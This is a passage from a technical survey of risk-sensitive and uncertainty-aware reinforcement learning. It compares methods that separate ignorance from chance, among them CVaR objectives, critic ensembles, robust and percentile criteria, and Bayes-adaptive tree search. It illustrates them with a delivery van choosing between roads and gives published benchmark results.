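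The windy-cliff test is a grid of 2 by 5 cells. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. On the ledge, the wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off the cliff, which restarts the environment. The ledge route has a mean return of 4.8, while the safe route always returns 4. With λ = 0.5, the agent should prefer the safe route once it estimates that the standard deviation of the ledge route's return is more than 1.6.

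Clements and colleagues compared four agents over 30 training runs each. QR-DQN, which explores by taking random actions, fell most often, because it took the ledge and also stepped off it at random. UA-DQN with λ = 0 took the ledge too, but fell only because of the wind. Both versions of UA-DQN with λ = 0.5 learned the safe route. The one that measured chance by the biased quantile variance of a single network took longer to settle on that route, and fell more often in the meantime, than the one that used the unbiased covariance.

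Overestimating risk led to more falls, probably because the safe route was also unfamiliar at first. The biased measure counts part of that unfamiliarity as chance, so the agent penalises the safe route even though its outcome involves no chance.

The test supports the unbiased estimator, but its environment is very small and the agent soon meets every hazard. In the larger experiment, on five simplified Atari games, UA-DQN scored well above QR-DQN, and 10–20% of its actions were still exploratory at the end of training. This is evidence for using ignorance to guide exploration. That experiment set λ = 0, which removes the penalty on chance, so the only evidence for the penalty comes from the ten-cell grid.

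*Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) extended the approach to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It uses the same measure, the average of quantile variances across critics. Its agent explores by shifting its preferred action in the direction that increases this measure fastest. On a simulated hopping robot, a version that also optimised the lower third of the predicted returns reached an average return of 1,742, compared with 1,111 for the ordinary algorithm. Using three critics instead of two raised the return from 1,382 to 1,632 in otherwise identical risk-neutral agents.

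The results were less favourable on a simulated power grid, where electricity demand changed at random between episodes. After 4,800 steps, the uncertainty-aware agent was far ahead, with a return of −48 against the ordinary algorithm's −123. By 15,000 steps it had improved only to −46, while the ordinary algorithm had reached −27. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that using ignorance to guide exploration may be harder in a random environment than in a deterministic one.

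### Choosing what to replay

More recent work uses the split by quantile to select training data. Deep agents store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. A common scheme, prioritised replay, samples a transition more often when the critic's prediction error on it is large. A noisy transition produces large errors even after the critic has learned all it can from it, so the agent keeps replaying that transition.

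*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) replaces the prediction error with a ratio of ignorance to chance. It measures ignorance as the disagreement between critics plus the squared distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the training target. The second term is needed because disagreement is zero when all critics start out identical or drift towards the same wrong answer, even if their predictions are far from the target. Disagreement, squared distance and chance add up to the average squared error over all critics and quantiles.

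The priority of a transition is then

½ log(1 + ignorance / chance).

The formula comes from a simple Bayesian calculation. Suppose you are estimating an unknown mean, your uncertainty about it has variance σ², and each observation has noise variance σₓ². One observation reduces the entropy of your estimate by ½ log(1 + σ²/σₓ²), so you learn more when your uncertainty is large relative to the noise.

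Dividing by chance probably does more than this derivation suggests. A single training target is itself noisy, so its squared distance from a perfect prediction equals the chance term on average. The modified ignorance therefore stays above zero in a noisy state even after perfect training, but its ratio to chance then averages one, however strong the noise is. This would help explain why the researchers got unsatisfactory results when they used the modified ignorance alone as the priority.

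In a test with five slot-machine arms of equal mean and increasing noise, prioritising by prediction error oversampled the noisiest arm. The new priority did almost as well as one based on the true distance from the mean, which a real agent can't know. Over three training runs on 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten critics had a higher median score with the new priority than with error-based priority. These agents maximise the mean return, so the result shows that the split helps learning but doesn't test whether it makes a risk estimate more accurate.

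### Ignorance further along the route

All these agents train on Bellman targets, which limits what their disagreement can measure. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that with such targets, UA-DQN measures only "one-step" ignorance. Suppose the van has crossed the bridge ten thousand times, and the policy then sends it down the undriven road. The two auxiliary networks may disagree widely about the road, but both have learned to match the same target for the bridge. They therefore agree on the bridge's value, even though it depends on a road the van has never driven.

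Kanazawa and colleagues likewise train all critics on one target, averaged over the ensemble. The critics' disagreement then fades wherever data are plentiful, and any remaining disagreement indicates how novel a state and action are. This is useful for exploration but leaves a serious gap for planning, because a car would get the warning only at the entrance to a road it had never driven, when it may be too late to choose another route.

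In *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2017) explicitly pass ignorance back from later states to earlier ones. They use a recursive equation to bound the posterior variance of the mean return for a state and action. The bound is a local term, for ignorance about the immediate step, plus the expected bound at the next state and action. The local term shrinks as visits accumulate. When an environment is too large to count visits, the method estimates this term from pseudo-counts, which are learned substitutes for the number of visits (*Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2019).

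*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) replaced the bound with an exact equation for the posterior variance U:

U(s, a) = γ²u(s, a) + γ²E[U(s′, a′)].

The expectation uses the averaged model and the agent's policy. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The local term u is one variance of the next value minus another. The first is computed under the averaged model, using values averaged over all models. The second is computed within each model, using that model's own values, then averaged over the models. This applies the total-minus-chance subtraction from the law of total variance to one step.

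With γ = 1, the undriven road has a variance of 475 under the averaged model and an average variance of 250 within models, so u and U are both 225. Crossing the bridge adds no epistemic uncertainty, so u is 0 there. The equation still gives the bridge a U of 225, or a standard deviation of 15, whereas the shared-target critics would give a standard deviation close to 0.

The exact equation also corrects an overestimate in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, which used a different local term, the variance across models of the expected next value. Suppose a fair coin at a fork sends the van down one of two undriven roads, each with a mean return of 5 and a U of 225, and knowing one road tells you nothing about the other. The mean return at the fork is the average of two independent unknowns, so its variance is half of 225, or 112.5. The older local term is 0 here, which leaves U at 225. The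 exact local term is −112.5, which reduces U to the correct 112.5. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that the older term is never smaller than the exact one.

Adding up variances step by step is valid only if ignorance about one step is independent of ignorance about later steps. Often the same unknown affects many steps. If the van's tyres grip ice worse than expected, they do so on every icy road, and the variance for the whole route is then larger than the sum of the variances for each step.

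A more basic limitation for a risk-sensitive agent is that U is the variance of the mean return, the quantity labelled ignorance in the split by critic. If critics A and B were the only two plausible models, U would be 0 even though they disagree about the tail. The uncertainty Bellman equations therefore propagate ignorance along the route without accounting for the tail. UA-DQN's measure includes the tail but covers only one step.

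### Disagreement about CVaR itself

The split by quantile gives every level equal weight, so it doesn't focus on the tail either. A more direct approach is to compute each critic's CVaR and take the variance across critics. The table compares this variance with the two earlier measures of ignorance for three pairs of critics. In the second pair, each critic has fifty quantiles. One predicts a return of 10 at every level, and the other predicts −90 at the lowest five levels and 10 at the rest.

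| Pair of critics | Variance of means | Average variance by quantile | Variance of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) and (0, 10), α = 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Only one predicts the ditch, α = 0.1 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| (4, 6) and (4, 14), α = 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

In the second pair, the critics differ over one tenth of the distribution. Averaging over all levels reduces the measured difference by a factor of ten, and comparing the means reduces it by a factor of a hundred. In the third pair, the critics differ only in the values they assign to the good outcomes. The variance of CVaR is therefore 0, which is appropriate if the agent's objective depends only on the lower half.

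Two driving systems from 2026 use this measure. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* trains five critics and computes CVaR at α = 0.25. Its ignorance term is the variance of the five CVaR values, and its chance term is the average variance within each critic's worst quarter of returns. By the law of total variance, the two terms sum to the variance of a return drawn from the worst quarter of a randomly chosen critic.

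This measure applies the split by critic inside the tail, and it has the same weakness there. If two critics had tail quantiles (4, 6) and (0, 10), their CVaR values would be equal and the measure would be 0, although the second critic predicts a much worse extreme.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) also measures ignorance by the variance of CVaR, averaged over the available actions. For chance, it averages the critics' tail quantiles and then takes the variance across levels, as in the split by quantile. Neither term therefore includes the critics' disagreement about the shape of the tail. For the same two sets of tail quantiles, this method would give 0 for ignorance and 9 for chance, out of a total of 13.

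The five-critic system uses its uncertainty estimate to adjust a safety filter, which corrects actions that would bring the car too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. It loosens the filter when uncertainty is low and tightens it sharply when uncertainty is in the highest few per cent. In simulated intersections, one version of the system completed 92.3% of drives and had a collision or other violation in 4.5%. Without the filter, 10.1% of drives had a violation. With a fixed filter, the car stalled and ran out of time in 86% of drives.

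Adapting the filter clearly matters, but the experiments do not test the split between ignorance and chance. The filter responds to their sum, so it would behave the same way if the entire sum were chance. No comparison removed the disagreement term or replaced it with another measure. The five critics also share an averaged Bellman target, so their disagreement again covers only one step. Random differences in their training data, and a fixed random network added to each critic, help keep them from becoming identical, but this does not show that the remaining disagreement tracks real ignorance.

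Abouelazm and colleagues directly compare measuring disagreement about CVaR with measuring it over the whole distribution. Their agent learns to cross intersections in the CARLA driving simulator and asks a rule-based expert for help when either kind of uncertainty is high compared with recent values. One version measures ignorance by the variance of CVaR, and the other by the average Wasserstein distance between critics, which compares their quantiles level by level.

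With advice in blocks of five steps, the CVaR version succeeded in 73.5% of drives in moderately dense traffic and the Wasserstein version in 72.6%. In the densest traffic, the rates were 60.7% and 57.8%. An agent without advice reached 67.0% in moderately dense traffic and 55.3% in the densest. With blocks of ten steps, the Wasserstein version did better in the densest traffic, at 60.6% against 59.3% for CVaR. Each figure comes from three training runs, with standard deviations from about 3 to 10 percentage points, so the differences between the two measures are too small to rank them, although Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that CVaR is consistently better.

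The same system uses the spread of CVaR values to decide when to stop following the expert. It treats the critics' CVaR values for an action as samples from a normal distribution and computes the probability that the agent's action is better than the expert's. Once this probability passes a threshold that falls over time, the agent takes back control. This helped when the agent could take advice for three quarters of its training, raising success in moderately dense traffic from 64.2% to 72.1%. When advice was limited to half of the training, success fell slightly, from 73.5% to 71.4%.

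## Objectives that respond to ignorance alone

An agent can respond to ignorance alone by taking the mean return within each plausible model and being cautious only about how those means differ. The van's icy road has one well-established model with a mean of 5, so its value is 5 however cautious the agent is. The undriven road has two plausible models, one with a mean of 10 and a weight of 0.9, the other with a mean of −40 and a weight of 0.1. A cautious agent values this road below its average of 5, so it takes the icy road.

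*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defends this approach for applications such as autonomous driving, arguing that these systems are nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty comes from missing information about the environment.

### A utility function over models

Their objective is to maximise

(1/β) log E[exp(β E[Z | M])].

The inner expectation averages the return Z within model M, and the outer one averages over the posterior. The agent avoids ignorance when β is negative and seeks it when β is positive. As β approaches 0, the objective approaches the ordinary mean. For small β, it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance of the models' mean returns. That variance is the ignorance term in the law of total variance.

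With β = −0.05, the exponentials for the undriven road are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(2) = 7.39. Their weighted average is 1.28, which gives the road a value of −5. The icy road keeps its value of 5.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis give two algorithms. The first uses dynamic programming and keeps a separate table of values for every model:

1. In each model, compute the value of every action as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
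2. Transform these values with the utility function U(x) = exp(βx)/β and average them with the posterior weights.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest average.
4. Set each model's value for the state to its own value for the chosen action, and repeat until nothing changes.

The posterior weights stay fixed throughout, so the plan does not account for what the agent might learn along the way. Accounting for this learning would require searching over policies that adapt to every possible history, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the task.

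The second algorithm trains a neural network policy by gradient ascent. Its gradient is an average of the ordinary policy gradients in the plausible models, with each model weighted in proportion to its posterior probability times exp(β × mean return). At β = −0.05, this raises the bad model's weight from 10% to 58%.

The algorithm has to estimate each model's mean return from simulated episodes, so chance can affect the result. If it simulated only one episode per model, it would apply the exponential to a single return instead of a mean, and the icy road would get a value of about −32 instead of 5. The agent therefore needs many episodes per model to be neutral to chance, and simulation already takes a lot of computation.

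The tests give only weak support for the method. They used a grid world with a penalty of 0.1 for each step and a penalty of 10 for stepping into water, which also ended the episode. The goal could be in either of two places. Over about 100 runs, risk-seeking agents lost more return, measured against the best risk-neutral policy. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing slightly in how often they fell into the water.

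In the other test, an investor had up to 20 steps to take an option whose price roughly doubled or halved at each step. The probability of a rise was 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85, depending on the model. The agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. The formula implies the opposite, since β = −0.001 is the closest of the three to neutral. The differences may therefore come from noisy or numerically unstable training.

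A revised version, *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2020), includes a more informative test. An agent moves along a chain of states towards a large reward at the end, but may fall back to the start. All the methods learned the same behaviour when the environment was the same in every episode, but only the ignorance-averse algorithm found a good risk-averse policy when each episode used a different environment.

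Ignorance aversion also gave good results on the CVaR of the return in the changing environments. The environment varied between episodes in those tests, so differences between environments were part of the return distribution that CVaR measures. In a single fixed environment, ignorance aversion does not necessarily improve CVaR.

### Percentiles and worst cases

*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) develops percentile optimisation, which replaces the utility function with a guarantee. The agent looks for the policy with the highest y such that the policy's mean return is at least y with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. For the undriven road, y is −40 at ε = 0.05 and 10 at ε = 0.1.

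This jump shows a weakness of percentiles. At ε = 0.1 the guarantee leaves out the bad model, so it would still be 10 if that model's mean were −4,000. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also tried CVaR across models, which averages the mean returns of the worst models and so reflects how bad they are. At level 0.2, the undriven road's CVaR is (0.1 × (−40) + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −15.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends the percentile criterion for learning from fixed datasets. If the guaranteed return is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or choose another strategy before deployment. However, finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large problem in reasonable time.

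Robust Markov decision processes are a more tractable substitute. The agent builds a set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − ε, then chooses the policy with the highest mean return in the worst model of the set. With probability at least 1 − ε, the policy's mean return in the true model is at least this worst-case value, which is therefore a lower bound on the percentile guarantee.

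The bound can be very loose because robust methods usually let the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately in each state, which makes dynamic programming possible. Suppose the van makes two deliveries, each on a different undriven road, and each road is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the other. At least one road is good with probability 0.99, so at ε = 0.05 the guaranteed mean for both deliveries is 10 − 40 = −30. An adversary that treats the roads separately makes both bad, which lowers the bound to −80.

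*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses several nested sets, each with its own confidence level, as a compromise between a single worst-case set and a full posterior. Suppose a driver is 80% confident that a road's accident probability is at most 0.05, 95% confident that it is at most 0.3, and knows nothing more. The worst means in the successive sets are 5, −20 and −90. The least favourable weights consistent with the driver's confidence give 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × (−20) + 0.05 × (−90) = −3.5. This is much less pessimistic than the −20 from the 95% set alone, but still takes the worst possibilities into account.

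### The credal rule and its two settings

The approaches above all average over chance within each model. The decision rule of Löhr and colleagues makes that averaging optional. For each decision, it computes

max over P in C of E_P[max(L − v, 0)],

and chooses the decision with the lowest result. L is the loss, which is the negative of the return. C is the credal set, and v is a threshold that about a share α of the losses exceed. The rule therefore minimises the worst-case expected excess loss.

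Its two settings are the tail level α and the credal set's cut-off c. The set contains every distribution whose likelihood is at least c times that of the best-fitting one. With c = 1, only the best-fitting distribution remains and the rule becomes plug-in CVaR. With α = 1, all losses count, so the rule minimises the worst-case mean loss and is averse to ignorance but neutral to chance.

The van's choice among three roads illustrates the settings. A detour always returns 3, the icy road has a known accident probability of 0.05, and a new road has eight recorded trips without an accident. With c = 0.15, the new road's accident probability can be anything up to 0.21. The table gives the lowest CVaR over each road's credal set. The rule compares these values if the threshold can be chosen freely for each road.

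| Cut-off c | Tail level α | New road | Icy road | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | New road |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | −40 | 3 | New road |
| 0.15 | 1 | −11 | 5 | 3 | Icy road |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | −90 | −40 | 3 | Detour |

At the other extreme, as c approaches 0, the set grows to include every distribution, and the rule guards against the worst possible outcome at any α. As α approaches 0 with c fixed, the rule guards against the worst outcome that some plausible distribution allows.

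For neural networks, Löhr and colleagues count similar training examples instead of exact repetitions. The network turns each input into a list of features, and each training example adds more evidence the closer its features are to the input's. With total evidence e, the credal set contains all distributions p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p̂ ‖ p) from the local estimate p̂ is at most log(1/c)/e. This set again allows an accident that has never occurred to have a probability of up to 1 − c^(1/e). The Kullback–Leibler set discussed earlier limits KL(p ‖ p̂) instead, so it assigns such an accident zero probability.

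Löhr and colleagues tested the complete method on medical images of tissue, which they corrupted at five levels of severity. Its CVaR at tail levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 was always at least as good as that of the risk-averse alternatives. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on lightly corrupted images and lower on heavily corrupted ones.

The method still relies on a plug-in estimate to choose the threshold v. It sets v by minimising the CVaR on held-out data, so v reflects only hazards that occur in those data. A severe unseen loss would still exceed v and count in the worst case, but v may not match the true tail level.

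### Accepting a danger once it is measured

In the third row of the table, the agent takes a road where one trip in twenty ends in the ditch, although a safe detour is available. Löhr and colleagues object that rules that average over outcomes may accept a known, severe risk like this one.

More data can make the agent's behaviour more dangerous. Suppose the new road is as icy as the first one, and other drivers keep recording trips on it. With α = 1 and c = 0.15, the agent prefers the new road to the detour once the highest plausible accident probability falls below 0.07. If 5% of the recorded trips end in an accident, this happens after about 560 trips, including 28 accidents. The agent then starts using the road because its estimate of the accident probability has become more precise.

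If an objective takes the mean return within each model and then applies a utility function, a percentile or a worst case across models, the agent maximises the ordinary mean once only one model remains plausible. This happens whether or not the objective uses a credal set. Maximising the mean suits a company whose many small losses average out, but not a passenger for whom a single accident could be disastrous.

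Driving may be nearly deterministic for a car on an empty road, but other drivers' decisions remain unpredictable to the car even after long experience. An agent that cares about its worst outcomes then needs to be cautious about chance as well as ignorance.

### Pessimistic value functions in offline learning

Most deep offline agents rely on an ensemble of critics rather than an explicit set of models. SAC-N, a widely used example, trains N critics to predict the mean return and uses their lowest prediction for the next action in its Bellman target. An action with little data then gets a low value if at least one critic predicts a poor return for it.

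*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) generalises this method as Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC). For each state, ERSAC builds a set of plausible value vectors, each with one entry per action. The Bellman target uses the vector that gives the current policy its lowest mean value. Like SAC-N, ERSAC also adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

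Suppose one critic values two roads at (10, −40), another values them at (−40, 10), and the policy picks each road half the time. The shape of the set matters:

- A box combines the lowest value for each road and gives −40. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this choice reproduces SAC-N.
- A convex hull contains only weighted averages of the critics' vectors. Both critics value the policy at −15, so the result is −15.
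- An ellipsoid starts from the average vector and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the policy's value across critics. Here that deviation is 0, so the result is again −15.

The box is too pessimistic because it makes both roads bad at once, which neither critic predicts. A robust decision process is too pessimistic in the same way when its adversary chooses each state's probabilities separately. The box and the hull give the same value for a policy that always takes the same road.

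A second version of ERSAC replaces the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network that takes an extra random input and produces a different set of values for each draw. A fixed, untrained component keeps these values different where data are scarce. If the values depend linearly on the random input, the network gives the ellipsoid's centre and shape without sampling.

Chenreddy and Delage trained data-collecting policies to be risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, to create datasets with different gaps. For example, a risk-averse policy that replaces a machine early collects little data on how a worn machine behaves. The table gives average scores over the three kinds of policy, where 100 is the score of a reference policy. The ellipsoids cover 90% of the ensemble's predictions.

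| Task and dataset size | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Data-collecting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement, 10 transitions per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 | 89 |

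The ellipsoid clearly helps with small datasets, most of all in LunarLander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The advantage shrinks as the datasets grow, and with 100 transitions per state in Machine Replacement, SAC-N scored 97 against the ellipsoid's 95. On the small Machine Replacement and CartPole datasets, every agent scored below the policy that had collected the data, so copying that policy would have been better.

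The Epinet version ranked among the top three methods on each of five Atari games. All these scores are average returns. They show that a better-shaped uncertainty set reduces needless pessimism, but they don't measure severe losses. ERSAC's critics predict mean returns, so it also accepts a well-understood risk of severe loss when the mean return is high enough.

Chenreddy and Delage note that without extra regularisation, ERSAC's critics can collapse to a single prediction. The uncertainty set would then shrink to a point and offer no protection, even for actions with almost no data. Other ensembles with a shared target can collapse in the same way.

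### Seeking ignorance or avoiding it

Pessimism makes sense when an agent cannot collect more data. An agent that is still learning has a reason to be optimistic instead, because visiting unfamiliar states reduces its ignorance. Changing the sign of β makes the utility objective optimistic. With β = 0.05 instead of −0.05, the undriven road is worth 8 instead of −5, and the van takes it.

An agent that always avoids what it is ignorant of may never learn about it. With β = −0.05, the van never drives the undriven road, so the bad model keeps its weight of 0.1 and the next decision is the same. Suppose the van has 100 trips to make and can continue after an accident. If it always takes the icy road, the expected totals are five accidents and a return of 500. If it instead tries the undriven road and switches back to the icy road after the first accident there, the expected totals are 0.6 accidents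 and a return of about 941.

Planning over all 100 trips removes the trap for a mildly cautious agent, but not for one that considers only the worst model. In the bad model, trying the road gives a mean total of about 410, which is less than 500. The worst-case agent therefore stays on the ice and gives up the 90% chance of finding a perfectly safe road.

*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, which Delage and Mannor published before their 2010 article, presented the percentile criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The agent is pessimistic when ε is small and optimistic when ε is large. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggest changing β over time when the agent expects its uncertainty to resolve later.

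An agent that seeks uncertainty also needs to distinguish ignorance from randomness. Suppose it adds half of each road's total standard deviation to that road's mean. The icy road then scores 5 + 0.5 × 21.8 = 15.9 on every trip, because its spread never shrinks. After five safe trips, the initially undriven road scores only 11.9, so the agent returns to the icy road, where it has nothing left to learn. A bonus for ignorance alone would leave the icy road's score at 5.

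*A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) describes this problem and argues that a weighted sum of the two uncertainties does not solve it. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training while aleatoric uncertainty does not, so the aleatoric term comes to dominate the sum. The paper's agent represents both in one return distribution and chooses the action whose return has the highest mean minus variance.

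The new agent earned more reward than agents that explored using epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or a weighted sum of the two, both in a highway driving simulator and in two Atari games with rare rewards. In the driving task, the agent guided by epistemic uncertainty alone did much worse, which supports caution about aleatoric uncertainty. But the new agent subtracts uncertainty, whereas an exploration bonus adds it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new measure and how much from the change of sign.

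*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent adjust its caution during training. It trains an ensemble and takes the mean return that each member predicts, so it is neutral to chance in the experiments. It then applies CVaR across these means, with a separate level between 0.1 and 1 for each state and action. After every step, it picks the level at which the CVaR value has changed least over training so far, with a small random adjustment.

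The level therefore depends on how the disagreement changes, not on its size. Suppose four of five critics value a road at 10 and the fifth raises its value from −40 to −20. The mean rises by 4 and the CVaR at level 0.2 rises by 20, so the method favours the mean and becomes less cautious. If the fifth critic stays at −40 and the other four fall to 6, the mean falls by 3.2 and the CVaR stays the same, so the method becomes more cautious. A steady value may still be unsafe, because critics that all make the same wrong prediction also produce one.

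The paper's explanation for why adaptation helps also changes. Its opening example is an agent that balances a pole on a cart and does best when it starts cautiously, becomes bolder and ends cautiously. In the later navigation and packing tests, DRL-ORA started bold and became more cautious once disagreement grew. DRL-ORA is designed to begin at the boldest setting, which partly explains its early boldness.

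The packing test gives the clearest evidence that adaptation helps. The agent chooses items for a knapsack of limited capacity, and nothing happens by chance. DRL-ORA learned faster than a version of itself with the level fixed at 1, and this comparison isolates the effect of adjusting caution about ignorance.

In the navigation test, a small drone had to reach a target among 2, 6 or 12 obstacles. DRL-ORA reached the target more often than TOP, an earlier method that switches between optimism and pessimism, succeeding in 92%, 81% and 64% of 500 test flights, compared with 90%, 78% and 60% for TOP. But it also collided more often, in 6%, 13% and 28% of flights, compared with 1%, 5% and 26% for TOP. Even a risk-neutral distributional agent collided less often than DRL-ORA, in 4%, 10% and 25% of flights, although it reached the target less often.

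## One risk measure over all plausible models

An agent can be cautious about both chance and ignorance by averaging the plausible models and then computing the CVaR of the resulting distribution. At α = 0.1, this pooled risk measure is −40 for both the undriven road and the icy road.

The objectives that are sensitive only to epistemic uncertainty approach the ordinary mean as data accumulate, but the pooled measure doesn't. Even if thousands of trips showed that the previously undriven road's accident rate was exactly 5%, its CVaR would still be −40.

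### Planning with a changing posterior

Rigter and colleagues apply the pooled measure to Bayes-adaptive problems, in which the posterior, and with it the averaged model, changes after every step. This matters when an episode has several steps, because one bad outcome makes the next more likely.

Suppose an episode consists of two trips on the undriven road. The road is bad with probability 0.1, and half of the trips on a bad road end in the ditch, so both trips end there with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. A planner that used the averaged model, with a fixed and independent 0.05 probability of ending in the ditch on each trip, would calculate 0.0025 instead. At α = 0.025, the CVaR of the total return is −180, but this planner would calculate −90.

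A planner that includes the history in the state can also decide in advance to switch roads after an accident, so it accounts for the value of what it will learn. The frozen model leaves this value out.

### One budget for bad models and bad luck

The main theoretical result extends the dual form of CVaR. The adversary may now multiply the prior weight of each model M by a factor δ(M), and the probability of each transition within that model by a factor ξ. For every model and every history of H steps, the factors must satisfy

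δ(M) × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/α,

and the changed weights and probabilities must still sum to one. The lowest expected return that the adversary can produce is the pooled CVaR.

At α = 0.1, the budget is ten. On the undriven road, the adversary can use the whole budget to raise the bad model's weight from 0.1 to 1. Or it can multiply that weight by five, to 0.5, and double the chance of the ditch within the bad model, from 0.5 to 1. In both cases, half of the trips end in the ditch and the expected return is −40.

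The probability of a history is a product of transition probabilities, each averaged over the models using the posterior at that step. By Bayes' rule, each posterior has the probability of the earlier observations in its denominator. The proof relies on these denominators cancelling in the product, which leaves the prior-weighted average of the whole history's probability under each model. The adversary's factors multiply each term of that average by at most 1/α, so no history becomes more than 1/α times as likely, which is the limit in the dual form of CVaR.

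The budget also limits the agent's protection against models it considers unlikely. Suppose the driver gives a weight of 0.001 to a model in which every trip ends in the ditch, and 0.999 to a model in which none does. At α = 0.1 the adversary can raise the bad model's weight to at most 0.01, so the CVaR is 9, the same as under a single fitted model in which the ditch has a probability of 0.001. The driver then prefers this road to a detour that always returns 3.

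That choice is reasonable if the weight is right. But the van would take the detour if the weight were above 0.007, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell a prior weight of 0.001 from one of 0.01 for a road without records. Rigter (2022) concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, that optimising risk is unlikely to mean much under a completely uninformative prior. If the prior leaves out a model, that model's weight stays at zero for every α.

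### The game and the tree search

To find a good policy, Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game between the agent and the adversary. The state includes a number y, which starts at α and keeps track of the budget:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary multiplies the averaged probability of each possible next state by a factor of at most 1/y.
3. The next state follows from the changed probabilities, and y is multiplied by the factor for that state.

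If α = 0.1 and the adversary makes ice five times as likely, y rises to 0.5 when ice occurs, and the adversary can then at most double any probability. Once y reaches 1, the adversary can no longer change the probabilities, so the agent maximises its mean return for the rest of the episode.

The game extends the recursion of Chow and colleagues and has the same flaw that Hau and colleagues found in that recursion, because a known environment is the case in which one model has all the weight. The agent in the game can react to y, which depends on the adversary's earlier choices, so its best value can be higher than the CVaR of any real policy. The flaw doesn't affect the result about the shared budget.

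The game is too large to solve exactly, so the algorithm, RA-BAMCP, uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many plays, builds a tree of the moves and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches. It runs 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

The adversary's moves are hard to search because its factors can take any value within the budget. The algorithm therefore starts the adversary with a short list of candidate moves and adds to it slowly. With the published settings, a position visited 100,000 times has only about ten candidates. To choose each new candidate, the algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the move that could plausibly hurt the agent most. Choosing candidates at random gave worse results for the same amount of computation.

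Rigter and colleagues tested RA-BAMCP on two problems. In a betting game, the player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, without knowing the probability of winning. Under the prior, the average probability of winning is 10/11, but most of the weight is on games that the player nearly always wins or nearly always loses. In a navigation task, the agent drives a car and chooses among four types of road with unknown travel times. Highways are fastest on average but can cause very long delays, while small lanes are slow and predictable.

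The table gives the CVaR each method achieved over 2,000 episodes at the level it was set to optimise. The risk-neutral agent always maximised the mean.

| Task and level | Tree search | CVaR with frozen average | Policy gradient | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 0.00 | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Betting, α = 0.2 | 20.09 | 19.33 | 19.85 | 17.07 |
| Navigation, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 20.65 | 23.92 | 5.56 |
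| Navigation, α = 0.2 | 27.76 | 20.42 | 24.70 | 21.46 |

In the betting game at α = 0.03, the planner with a frozen average underestimated the risk of a losing streak because it treated rounds as independent. The probability of losing the first two rounds is 0.05 under the prior, but would be 0.008 if rounds were independent. As a result, the planner lost all its money in at least 3% of episodes, although a player who never bets keeps 10. At α = 0.2, the differences between the cautious methods are within the margin of error.

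The tree search was the only method that did well in all four rows, but its risk aversion reduced its mean return. In the navigation task, its mean return at α = 0.03 was 29.6, compared with 50.2 for the risk-neutral agent.

Each episode's environment came from the same prior that the agents used, so the prior was correct. The tests therefore show that the search optimises its objective reasonably well, but not how it performs with a mistaken prior. Rigter also reports difficulty scaling the method beyond these toy problems. If the search finds a poor strategy for the adversary, the agent's policy doesn't optimise CVaR.

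### 1R2R and a new budget at every step

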